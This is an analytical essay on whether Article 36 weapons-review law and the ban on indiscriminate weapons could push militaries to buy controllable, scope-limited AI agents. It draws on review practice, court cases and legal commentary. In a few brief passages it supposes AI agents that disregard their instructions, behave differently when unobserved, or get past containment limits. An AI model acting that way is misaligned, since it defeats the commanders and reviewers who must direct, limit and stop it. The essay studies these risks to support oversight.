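# Could military weapons-review law create state demand for controllable, scope-limited AI agents?

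## The duty to review new weapons and the argument built on it

A weapons review is a state's legal check, usually before fielding, of whether its forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Military or government lawyers compare the weapon with the rules that bind their state, chiefly international humanitarian law (also called the law of war), which protects civilians and limits how armed forces may fight. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), traces the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its signatories renounced small explosive projectiles and agreed to revisit the subject as science improved their armaments. Sweden and the United States had formal review procedures by 1974, and in 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions made review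 a treaty duty.

If the law forbids weapons that nobody can control, and states must check new weapons for this before fielding them, militaries might become large customers for controllable AI, and their spending might fund research that makes AI safer in general. The steps in this argument depend on how a review works.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a laser designator. A method is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of each new item, the state must decide whether using it would break the Protocol, or other international law binding on that state, "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states belong to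 the Protocol, but according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, observers know of fewer than twenty that carry out reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

The duty already applies at the study stage, when a ministry pays a company or a university to look into a possible weapon, though Buchan thinks a fairly light check is enough at that point. During development, engineers build and test prototypes, which gives the lawyers more to examine. Acquisition means obtaining a weapon from someone else, including buying one off the shelf, and the buyer must reach its own judgement rather than rely on the seller's or another state's. Adoption is entry into service. Lawand and colleagues give a practical reason to start early and repeat the review. Procurement can take years, and a ministry that consults its lawyers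 only at the end may find that it has paid for something it cannot use.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means a reviewer can give a more specific answer than yes or no. Some weapons, such as poison, are unlawful however an army uses them, but most are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, and the reviewer has to say which. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon, which he thinks a reviewer should allow against structures and vehicles but never against people.

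A review can therefore end in approval, rejection or conditional approval. Lawand and colleagues hold that the state is legally required to halt the project if the reviewer rejects the weapon. Conditions may be limits on use, which the military writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures, or changes to the weapon itself, which the developer must make before approval. The type of condition matters a great deal to industry, because a required change means more engineering work, while a commander can satisfy a limit on use by issuing an order.

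The lawyers' findings are formally advice, but Goussac and Liivoja argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that a finding of illegality should override all advice in favour of the weapon. Even if the weapon is found lawful, the decision-maker can still reject it on technical, strategic or ethical grounds.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The phrase comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which adds that a state need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle does not fail review because someone could shoot a prisoner with it. Expected use does include what soldiers will do under their doctrine and operating procedures. If a reviewer learns that an army plans to fire a munition with a very wide blast into towns, the reviewer must consider its effects there.

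The phrase is hard to apply to AI agents. "Misuse" implies that a person departs from the intended use, but an agent might disregard its instructions even when everyone around it follows the manual. If trials show that this happens occasionally, a lawyer could reasonably treat it as either part of expected use or a malfunction, and the choice affects the result of the review.

### One review, from request to opinion

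Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. Goussac and Liivoja recount that, during the drafting of the Protocol, some governments proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes one national system, in which serving military lawyers review a weapon at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. The lawyers receive the trial data, including live-firing results and computer modelling. They send their draft advice to the procurement team, which checks that they have understood the technology, and two lawyers sign the final version. If they decide that a piece of equipment, such as a new tactical radio, needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review".

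Many states keep their weapons reviews confidential, but the American file on one rifle bullet, the MatchKing, is public. Parks (2012), who wrote the main legal opinion, recounts the case in *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition*. The firm Sierra designed the bullet for target shooting. It has a small opening at the tip, a by-product of a manufacturing method that makes the bullets more uniform. Sierra called it a "hollow point", and to military lawyers that name suggested the bullets prohibited by an 1899 Hague declaration, those that "expand or flatten easily in the human body".

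On 4 September 1980 the Army Marksmanship Unit asked the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer, whether soldiers could shoot MatchKing bullets in competitions. A week later his office said yes, and added that a request to use them in combat would probably be approved too. No request came, and the Army packed the bullets in boxes marked "Not for Combat Use". In September 1985 the office wrote an opinion on combat use without being asked, after consulting the State Department and the lawyers of the Navy and Air Force.

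Army trials found the bullet 36% more accurate than the existing match ammunition at 300 metres and 32% more accurate at 600; the Marine Corps measured gains of 28% and 20%. The bullet behaved like the standard military round when it struck a body, and Sierra advised hunters against using it. Burton summarises the legal reasoning in The Army Lawyer's *International and Operational Law* (2006). The lawyers applied the Hague declaration, which the United States has not ratified but whose principles it follows. They also applied the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which requires weighing injury against military need. They found that the open tip was there to improve accuracy and did not make the bullet expand, and that an accurate bullet helps a sniper to spare civilians. The opinion concluded only that military snipers could lawfully use this bullet in combat.

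In 1988 the Navy, apparently unaware of the approval, bought 280,000 MatchKing bullets with the tips polished shut, hoping this would make them lawful in combat. In 2003 Army lawyers approved a new 6.8 mm cartridge after ballistics tests, then had an FBI laboratory cut open bullets from the production line. The laboratory found a deep cavity that the test ammunition had lacked, and the lawyers withdrew their approval. Testers have since cut open every projectile under review, because an approval means little if the bullets the factory ships differ from the ones the lawyers reviewed.

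### The terms of the argument

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps and acts on its surroundings with little human input. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes agents built on a large language model. The model interprets an instruction, plans the steps, and uses software tools to search databases, run code or direct sensors. It checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal. In her example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which one. The agent compares feeds from all available sensors and returns a probable answer with its reasons.

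Davidovic thinks it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, but the US Department of Defense has explicit plans for them. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in battle management, and days later its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for autonomous vehicles.

An agent is controllable if the people responsible for it can direct, correct and stop it. If the commander learns that the hostage has escaped and calls off the search, a controllable agent releases the sensors it was using. A scope-limited agent is restricted by design to set targets, places, times, networks or actions. Buchan's example is defensive software that works only inside a state's own computer networks. He would require a new review if engineers altered it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks.

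A system's predictability is how well people can foresee its behaviour and effects in the conditions of use, which is different from how well it performs. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A commander who has those test results can predict when the vehicle is likely to fail, and can keep it at its base when it rains. Its behaviour is harder to predict in a city unlike any place where it was tested.

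Containment means outside limits that keep a system's effects within bounds whatever the system tries to do. A drone with fuel for twenty kilometres cannot hit a town fifty kilometres away, even if its software picks a target there. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when no one is watching it. An aligned AI agent doing intelligence work, with orders to list only vehicles that carry weapons, applies the same standard whether or not an analyst is checking the list. The drone's fuel limit holds even if its software is not aligned, so a military can buy systems with a good deal of containment without learning anything about alignment.

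### Six premises

The argument that weapons law could lead to safer AI has six premises. The first four concern law and legal practice, the fifth concerns how militaries behave as buyers, and the sixth is technical. The argument needs all six, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for the failure of another.

1. States are bound to review new weapons, or do so anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol, but the argument can do without an answer if the main buyers of military AI review their weapons in any case. The premise fails if those buyers hold no reviews, or hold them only on paper. Because the work is mostly secret, Buchan notes, some observers already doubt its rigour.

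2. AI agents fall within review. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI systems fit "squarely" into a legal tradition that looks to a tool's effects and not to its physical form. An agent that selects and fires on targets is the easy case. Many military agents will sort intelligence, draft plans or manage supplies, and if lawyers treat most of these as they treat a new radio, the premise is false for the larger part of the market.

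3. The law forbids what cannot be controlled. Article 51 of the Protocol bans attacks with weapons that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects it cannot limit. In a 2019 post on its law blog the ICRC drew the consequence for AI: a weapon system beyond human control would be unlawful by its very nature. Against this, the ban might catch only weapons that no one could aim or confine under any conditions. An erratic agent would then be lawful as long as there were some place, an empty stretch of sea for instance, where its errors could not reach civilians.

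4. Reviewers enforce this on software. Buchan thinks that technical experts carry the burden of satisfying reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure, and that reviewers who remain unsatisfied may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval. Yet the ICRC concedes that the law gives no clear answer on how much predictability a weapon needs. A record of lawyers passing software on thin evidence, or never seeing the updates that change it, would count against the premise.

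5. Militaries respond by buying control rather than by avoiding the rule. The MatchKing's history contains both reactions to a supposed legal obstacle: the Navy paid for a modified bullet, while for years the services left a more accurate one out of combat. With AI agents a military could also restrict the system by order, call it something other than a weapon, or narrow what its lawyers review. The premise can fail in a less obvious way too. Commanders have their own reasons to want weapons that obey them, and if they would have bought the same controls without any review, the law has created no demand.

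6. What they buy helps alignment. Here the test is whether the methods carry over to agents in general. If the money goes into geographic boundaries, cut-off switches and trials of one weapon on one range, or if the results stay classified, then militaries could spend heavily on control and leave developers no better able to make a general-purpose agent do what they intend when nobody is watching.

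## Which AI agents count as a weapon, means or method of warfare

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the Protocol does not define those terms. Klonowska (2022) writes that the drafters deliberately left them open so that states could not avoid review by inventing tools that fitted no definition. States and scholars agree that AI agents which select and fire on targets need a review, but they disagree about many other agents.

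### From "attack" to "means of warfare"

Lawyers usually define a weapon as something a force can use to carry out an attack. Under the Protocol, "acts of violence against the adversary" count as attacks even when they are defensive, so a system that only shoots down incoming rockets is still a weapon. According to Buchan, an act is violent if it kills or injures people, or captures, destroys or neutralises objects.

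States such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland review whole weapon systems, because a missile is little use without sensors and software. In a joint paper for United Nations talks in 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed that a component belongs to the system if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. In their example, a military buys and installs a targeting sensor as a critical part of a missile system, so the reviewer has to consider the sensor together with the missile. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan also cites, was much narrower and included only components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read literally, that excludes both the sensor and the software that interprets its signals.

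Lawyers long treated "means and methods" as a pair, with "means" referring to a weapon's design and "methods" to how a force expects to use it. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, separated the two. His definition of a means, which is the usual one, covers equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. Klonowska gives mine-clearance vehicles as an example. The definition can include software that harms nobody by itself, but its limits are imprecise. The Netherlands and Switzerland conceded in 2017 that what counts as a means, other than a weapon, "is up for debate". Buchan thinks that attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones is a method and needs a review, but that a particular unit's tactics do not need one.

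If a state reviews weapons, means and methods alike, it seldom has to decide which of them a system is. The distinction matters in the United States because its policy requires the review of "weapons or weapon systems" but, as Buchan notes, not of means or methods in general. The policy therefore applies to an American AI agent only if the agent is a weapon or part of one.

### Interceptors and target lists

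Israel's Iron Dome is the easiest case. It detects projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, works out when falling debris would do least harm, decides to fire and adjusts the interceptor's course in flight. Buchan treats all of this as one weapon system because it runs without interruption from identifying the target to engaging it. It is also one weapon system under the Dutch and Swiss test. The United States and Israel, which review weapons as a matter of policy, would also have to review the interceptor. A reviewer who applied the 1979 American definition strictly might examine the missile and leave out the targeting software, but would then struggle to judge whether the armed force can direct the weapon at a military objective.

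Israel used Lavender and Gospel in its war with Hamas, with people making decisions between the software's output and a strike. According to the press reports that Buchan relies on, Lavender combines data from many sources to mark suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and others plan and carry out the strikes. Both are decision-support systems, which advise people and leave the decision to them.

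Buchan still classes both as means of warfare, because they help a force find targets. He adopts the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) test that a surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". He therefore excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls for reviews of decision-making AI that affects the use of weapons, though it classes as methods of warfare any systems that influence how a force uses weapons.

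Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find it "less clear" how far Article 36 covers decision support systems, because these systems inform a legal judgement but do not carry it out. They add that states have not yet addressed the question systematically. American policy would require a review only if the lawyers decided that the software was part of a weapon system. Israel's 2016 public statement on the subject refers to "new weapons" and does not settle whether a system like Lavender counts as one.

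One proposal would bring more of this software within the American rules. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Bondar and Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software directing a fleet of drones is itself a weapon system if it can select and engage targets without a human operator. The paper would apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that can do this, whether it runs inside a munition or in a command post. The paper is about the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, but a lawyer deciding what to review could use the same reasoning. That reasoning would not cover Lavender as Buchan describes it, because a person still approves each target.

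### Agents that attack computer networks

A cyber agent might look for flaws in an enemy's network, write code to exploit them and shut machines down. The Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines cyber weapons as tools used, designed or intended to injure people or damage objects. An agent that opens a dam's floodgates clearly qualifies, but one that erases a supply database may not, because it does no physical damage. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that take a broader view, under which an attack can include disabling a network or deleting data. On that view, the agent that erases the database is also a weapon.

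*Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, discusses a 2019 article in which Biller and Schmitt argue that computer code is not a means of warfare at all and that hostile cyber operations are a method. If they are right, a party to the Protocol would still have to review the method, but a state that reviewed only weapons would have nothing to review. The American position does cover some cyber tools, however, since the State Department's legal adviser said in 2012 that states should review weapons "including those that employ a cyber capability".

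Spying is the usual exception. Klonowska excludes passive collection of information from the means of warfare, and Australia and Canada both say that only some cyber tools qualify. Agents make this exception harder to apply, because a program that maps a network to gather intelligence could later use the same tools to disable it. Whether the agent needs a review then depends on what its users plan to do with it and what they have permitted it to do.

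Germany has raised the further difficulty that engineers often develop cyber tools while planners prepare the operation, because each tool usually exploits a weakness in one particular target. The legal review then overlaps with the precautions that the law requires before any attack. An agent that writes its own attack code during the operation makes review harder still, because a lawyer has no finished tool to examine beforehand. The reviewer would have to judge the agent itself, along with any limits on the networks it may enter and the actions it may take. Of the five cases, this is the one in which review seems most likely to create demand for scope limits in software.

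### A language model in the planning staff

A general-purpose language model has no single military use. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that debate and regulation should focus on particular systems and their uses, and quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. For weapons review, this implies that the reviewer assesses the military's use of the model, and that the same model may need a review in one office but not in another. Buchan reasons similarly that when a state develops surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins once the state decides that the software has a military application.

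Klonowska offers four tests for equipment that is not a weapon:

1. Could its use lead to a breach of international law?
2. Is it integral to important military decisions, such as the choice of targets?
3. Does it interpret, translate or filter information, as opposed to just displaying it?
4. Does the military intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

Her longer treatment, the book chapter *Article 36* (2022), sets out a slightly different version and calls for a review only if all four answers are yes.

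Suppose a planning staff licenses a model and uses it to summarise intelligence reports and rank three ways of assaulting a town. The model might leave out the one report that mentions a civilian shelter, and that risk meets the first test. The use also meets the other tests, because the officers build their plan on the ranking, the model's output determines which information they see, and the plan is for combat. Klonowska would therefore require a review. The ICRC would too if the ranking influences how the force uses its weapons, and Buchan would if the summaries feed into the choice of targets. The American policy would not require one, since a planning aid is neither a weapon nor, on any ordinary reading, part of one. If the staff used the model only to write a training timetable, that use would fail the fourth test, and no one in this debate would ask for a review.

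Much planning lies between these examples. A model might help a headquarters set the aims of a campaign months before anyone draws up a target list. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a decision to use force can originate at that early stage, which suggests that a rule limited to target selection would miss some of the model's influence. Officers with a general-purpose tool will also ask it new questions, and they can go from using it for timetables to using it for targets without a procurement decision that would alert the lawyers.

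### An agent that handles supplies

An agent that forecasts demand for spare parts, orders fuel and schedules lorries is the clearest example of an agent outside weapons review. Klonowska's fourth test excludes ordinary supply work, American policy does not cover it, and Buchan's treatment of navigation software suggests that it falls outside review too. In their 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja list maintenance and logistics among the main military uses of AI, and warn that some uses, such as an unarmed surveillance vessel, do not match the categories states review.

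The word "direct" in McClelland's definition excludes most supply agents, even though an army cannot fire shells until they are delivered and a mine-clearance vehicle, which also harms nobody, counts as a means. Excluding an agent on this ground is less convincing if it allocates scarce guided munitions and leaves a brigade near a town with only unguided ones, since that choice affects how the brigade will fight and how many civilians it may hurt. A reviewer could reasonably call that agent a means of warfare. Routine supply agents remain outside the definition, and to the extent that militaries spend their money on those, weapons review gives developers no reason to make them more controllable.

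### What the label "decision support" can hide

The same targeting software could be built in two versions. The first sends a target's coordinates straight to an armed drone. The second shows them to an officer, who has twenty seconds to press "approve". Both make the same mistakes. The first is part of an autonomous weapon system and needs a review. The second is decision support, so a state that reviews only weapons can field it without a review, while a state that also reviews means of warfare has to decide whether it counts as one.

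The officer is a safeguard only if they have the time and information to disagree. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and says that a person who attacks on that output alone is in effect a rubber stamp. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the Israeli military set up Gospel to move quickly from recommendation to strike. They write that without carefully designed checks, such a system could become automated targeting in practice while a human kept formal control.

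The label "decision support" is accurate as long as a person approves each strike. But a military can buy software under that label, train its staff to depend on it, and remove the approval step years later. The lawyers would then see the software for the first time when it was already hard to replace.

### When a change makes a system new

Article 36 applies only to new weapons, means and methods, but AI agents keep changing. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), Goussac and Liivoja point out that militaries increasingly obtain AI as a service that is updated and retrained during use. They ask when these changes make a system new enough to need another review.

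Buchan would require a new review when a system changes materially or the state's legal obligations change. For the first condition he cites the Tallinn Manual, which refers to "significant changes". Letting defensive software pursue attackers is a material change, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not. National thresholds differ. According to a Belgian officer cited in a 2016 ICRC blog post, Belgium reviews a weapon again when a modification alters its function, and adding an accessory can be enough. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, which on its face is stricter.

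A new tool or permission is the easiest change to judge. If a planning agent can now send orders to drones, its function has changed, even though the model is the same. The ICRC notes that a weapon can become autonomous through a software update, or merely through a change in military doctrine. Retraining is harder to classify because the agent still identifies tanks but may now mistake different things for tanks. Replacing the underlying model is harder still, because the supplier may present the new version as a simple improvement, and the buyer will not know what else has changed until someone tests it.

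For these reasons, some lawyers want review to continue throughout a system's life. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders took this position in 2023, and Australia adopted it for autonomous weapon systems in its 2024 guide to weapons reviews. Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, explains the approach in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). During design, lawyers tell developers what the law requires. They decide whether the system is lawful before it is first used in armed conflict, then monitor whether it remains lawful while it is in service.

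The Australian guide adds a "functional review" of the software. Lawyers identify the system's functions that targeting law regulates, and testing then covers those functions in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Australia planned to trial this over one to two years. Australia still uses the idea of material change, though. An internal instruction that its Department of Defence released under freedom of information rules requires a review of "new or materially modified" weapons before they enter service.

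Buchan rejects continuous review as a reading of Article 36 because the treaty covers only what is new, so a weapon already in service needs another review only after a material change. This rule is easy to follow for a rifle or a missile, since somebody decided to change the weapon and knows what they changed. But the military has to test an AI agent after an update to learn whether the change was material, and an agent that learns in service can change without any engineer deciding to change it. Buchan's rule therefore requires much of the monitoring that Australia wants. The main difference is that his rule would let engineers do the monitoring and call the lawyers when they find something, while the Australian system keeps lawyers involved throughout. Under either approach, an agent with a fixed model and a fixed list of tools would need fewer reviews, which gives military buyers a modest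 reason to prefer one.

### Common Article 1 as a wider basis

Under Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Goussac and Liivoja argue that this includes a duty of due diligence. A state that fields military AI without assessing whether the system can be used lawfully, they say, has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Article 1 does not mention weapons, means or methods, so it suits decision-support systems better than Article 36 does. It is not limited to the period before use, so it can cover an agent that changes in service. It also binds states outside the Protocol, including the United States and Israel. If Goussac and Liivoja are right, a military cannot avoid a review by calling an agent a decision-support system.

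The ICRC said in 2019 that a duty to review new weapons follows from Common Article 1, and CCDCOE lists Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland as sharing that view. The United States and Israel have not accepted any legal duty to review weapons. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review before a state fields a new weapon, means or method, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. In his view, it covers only compliance with international humanitarian law, not human rights law or other rules, and does not apply while a state is still studying, developing or buying the system.

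The extension to decision support is easier to challenge, because Common Article 1 does not say how a state must ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. A government could reply that it already takes reasonable steps by training its officers and having lawyers check each operation. The United States described its practice in a similar way in 2012, saying that it reviews new weapons and then, separately, each operation that uses them. Under this practice, a lawyer might approve every strike on a target list even though no one had reviewed the software that produced the list.

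The difference in timing that Buchan identifies also affects the design of AI agents. If the duty arises only shortly before fielding, the developers will have already finished the agent, and the easiest way to satisfy the lawyers will often be to add an instruction for its users.

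## The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be controlled

No treaty bans AI agents as a class, so a lawyer who reviews one has to apply the general rules on weapons. The first test in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) is whether a force can direct the weapon at military objectives and limit its effects to them. A military objective is a target that a force may lawfully attack, such as a tank or a command post. A weapon that fails this test is indiscriminate, and no state may use it. The argument's third premise, that the law forbids what cannot be controlled, depends on how many AI agents would fail this test.

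### What the rule forbids

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I describes three kinds of indiscriminate attack. Under (a), the attackers do not direct the attack at a specific military objective. Under (b), they use a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Under (c), they use one whose effects "cannot be limited" as the law requires. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* repeats all three as Rule 12 of its study of customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. On that view, all three bind the United States and Israel, and also apply in civil wars. Rule 71 of the same study bans weapons that are indiscriminate "by nature", meaning those that fit the description in (b) or (c).

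A weapon too inaccurate to aim at a specific target falls under (b). Germany fired V-2 rockets at London in 1944 and 1945 from about 300 kilometres away, and many missed by several kilometres. The crews could expect to hit the city, but not a particular factory or barracks in it.

A contagious biological weapon falls under (c). A saboteur can easily aim it by releasing a germ inside a single barracks, but the infected soldiers then go home on leave and infect their families. In practice a reviewer never needs the general rule here, because a 1972 convention bans all biological weapons, including some that the general rule might not. Anthrax, for example, rarely passes from one person to another, so a force could perhaps confine its effects to an enemy camp in an empty region.

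An attack can fall under (a) even if the weapon is not defective. PAX's *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a study of war crimes trials by a Dutch peace organisation, describes the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose Bosnian Serb troops besieged Sarajevo. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, and its appeal judges sentenced him to life imprisonment. All the individual shellings in the charges involved mortars. One expert testified that a skilled crew could land mortar rounds within 40 metres of a target, while the defence called mortars imprecise and blamed errors for some of the harm. The prosecution replied that if the crews were so inaccurate, Galić had to consider that when choosing his weapons. The judges never ruled on whether mortars were lawful, because the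 case depended on how his troops had used them.

A ruling of that kind gives an army reason to train or punish its commanders, but not to buy a different mortar. Law will usually create demand for controllable AI agents only when the fault lies in the agent itself rather than in how commanders use it.

### The Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb

International courts have seldom ruled that a weapon is indiscriminate, but the ICTY did so in the case of Milan Martić. Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, had his forces fire Orkan rockets into Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. The rockets hit streets, a school, a children's hospital and the national theatre, among other places. They killed seven people and injured at least 214.

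The ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007) describes the weapon, the Orkan, which fires unguided rockets with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Each rocket fired at Zagreb released 288 bomblets about 1,000 metres above the ground, and each bomblet contained 420 steel pellets, or about 120,000 per rocket. At maximum range the targeting error was one kilometre in any direction. The crews fired from close to that range, so a rocket aimed at the defence ministry could have come down anywhere in a circle of about three square kilometres, in a city of almost 800,000 people. Each rocket's bomblets covered about two hectares.

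An artillery expert, Jožef Poje, gave the court figures from a Bosnian Serb army firing table, which lists how far Orkan rockets usually stray at each distance. PAX reports that the table gave a "probable error" at 40 kilometres of 159 metres in range and 173 metres to the side. In each direction, half of all rockets land within one probable error of the average point of impact, and practically all land within four. The rockets would therefore scatter over a rectangle of about 1.4 by 1.3 kilometres even if the crew aimed perfectly.

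Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including two ministries, the airport and the presidential palace. The judges called this irrelevant, because the rockets could not hit any of them specifically. On appeal, Martić argued that the Orkan was precise and that his only alternative was a more powerful rocket. The appeal judges rejected his claim of precision and said it did not matter whether he had another artillery system. The ICRC (2020) likewise describes the bans in Article 51(4) as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". So a government could not defend an uncontrollable AI agent by showing that nobody knew how to build a better one.

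The trial judges wrote that the Orkan "is an indiscriminate weapon", but based this partly on "the firing range in this specific instance". The appeal judges wrote in one place that Martić's forces had "used" the Orkan "as an indiscriminate weapon". PAX takes this wording as a sign of how hard it is to condemn a weapon in itself. The Orkan was mainly meant to hit soldiers and armoured vehicles, and an army could have fired it at a large tank formation in open country without endangering civilians. The safest reading of the case is that the Orkan was indiscriminate at that range against that city.

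The same court came closer to condemning a weapon outright in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who took over from Galić at Sarajevo. His forces launched "modified air bombs", aircraft bombs with rocket motors attached. The trial judges described them as highly inaccurate and very powerful, and found them to be indiscriminate weapons.

### Two readings of the ban

On the narrow reading, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it has no lawful use. CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example of a legal review of malware, quotes the Tallinn Manual's version: a weapon does not break the rule "to the extent" that users can limit its effects "in particular circumstances". This fits the wording of Article 51, since a weapon that crews can aim in one setting is not one that "cannot" be aimed. Supporters of the narrow reading can add that other rules already cover weapons used in the wrong place.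 Almost every AI agent would pass this test, because there is nearly always some isolated place or network where it could operate without harming civilians.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the broader view that a force must be able to use an autonomous weapon system lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. If an army buys a drone for fighting in towns, showing that it would be harmless in a desert would not be enough for it to pass.

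The ICRC also argues that some systems are indiscriminate because people cannot understand them. If an autonomous weapon's design prevents its users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is especially concerned about systems that continue to learn after an attack begins, because they may apply force in ways their users did not foresee. It is also concerned about complex swarms, whose members can interact to produce behaviour that none of them would show alone. People can describe such a swarm's performance only in probabilities, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate its effects well enough to direct or limit them. It concludes that machine-learning systems of this kind "would likely be indiscriminate by nature".

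The two readings are closer in practice than they look because a reviewer can attach conditions to an approval. If a lawyer approves a drone only for use against warships on the open sea, the open sea becomes its expected setting, and the drone might pass both the ICRC's test and the narrow one. The readings still differ when an army wants to use a system where nobody can foresee its effects. The narrow reading leaves that problem to commanders, who must not launch an unlawful attack, while the ICRC's reading would stop the army from fielding the system for that purpose.

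The ICRC's point about probabilities is weaker than it may seem, because armies lawfully fire artillery, and an artillery firing table is also a list of probabilities. Shells scatter in much the same way on every range, but a learning system's errors depend on its surroundings, and testers cannot try it in all of them. It may therefore be impossible to produce a reliable table for the swarm.

The ICRC also wants a new treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. It presents the treaty as a way to clarify and strengthen existing law, but the proposal is also a sign that many states do not accept that the law already bans these weapons. In the paper's main text, the proposed ban covers systems whose "effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, while the summary refers to "functioning and effects". The difference could matter a great deal to AI developers. As Buchan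 notes, developers cannot always explain why systems built on neural networks act as they do, so a strict rule about functioning could exclude most modern AI. A rule about effects could still allow an AI agent that nobody fully understands, if something else limits the harm it can do.

### Unpredictable behaviour and uncontrolled effects

The existing rule concerns a weapon's effects, meaning what it hits and how far the harm spreads. A system can behave unpredictably and still have limited effects. For example, a navy might have an underwater drone that chooses its targets with a neural network its own engineers cannot explain. The drone has fuel for twenty kilometres, and the navy releases it in the middle of an enemy fleet, more than twenty kilometres from any civilian ship. The navy cannot say which ship the drone will attack, but every ship it can reach is a warship. The drone is lawful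 on the narrow reading. It might also pass the ICRC's test if the navy never used it anywhere else, although the ICRC could object that the navy still cannot direct it at a particular target.

Effects can also be predictable and still be uncontrollable. Epidemiologists who know how long a disease takes to develop and how many people each patient infects on average may forecast an outbreak accurately, but that does not confine the disease to soldiers. The harm from the Orkan was predictable too. The trial judges found that those involved knew what the rockets would do to Zagreb, and that nobody could doubt it after the first day's news coverage. The judges relied on that knowledge when they concluded that Martić had deliberately made civilians the object of attack.

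A cyber tool can be indiscriminate even when its operators fully control it. Vestner and Borgesano write that lawyers consider a tool indiscriminate if its makers designed it to attack all users of a website, whether or not they are combatants. Such a tool might work exactly as specified, but it would still fail legal review because its specification does not distinguish combatants from civilians.

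The underwater drone passes only because there are no civilians within its limits. If an equally opaque flying drone were programmed never to cross a town's boundary, the limit would protect the neighbouring villages but would not direct the drone at soldiers inside the town. The army also cannot treat the whole town as its target. The ICRC points out that, under Article 51, bombarding several separate military objectives in a populated area as though they were one is indiscriminate. The drone therefore has to distinguish soldiers from residents, and a reviewer needs evidence about how it does so.

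The effects of a weapon must be limited "as required" by humanitarian law, which accepts some incidental harm to civilians if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage the attackers expect. An army may therefore field a drone that sometimes harms civilians, but not one that fires at whoever happens to be there.

The third premise is only partly right as a statement of law. The law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control, but it does not clearly forbid AI agents whose behaviour nobody can predict. A military buyer can often comply by keeping the agent away from civilians or by limiting its fuel, weapons or connections. The rule creates demand for reliability in the agent itself mainly where those external limits are not enough: in towns, on networks that soldiers and civilians share, or wherever the agent might get past the limits.

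### An agent that leaves its authorised network

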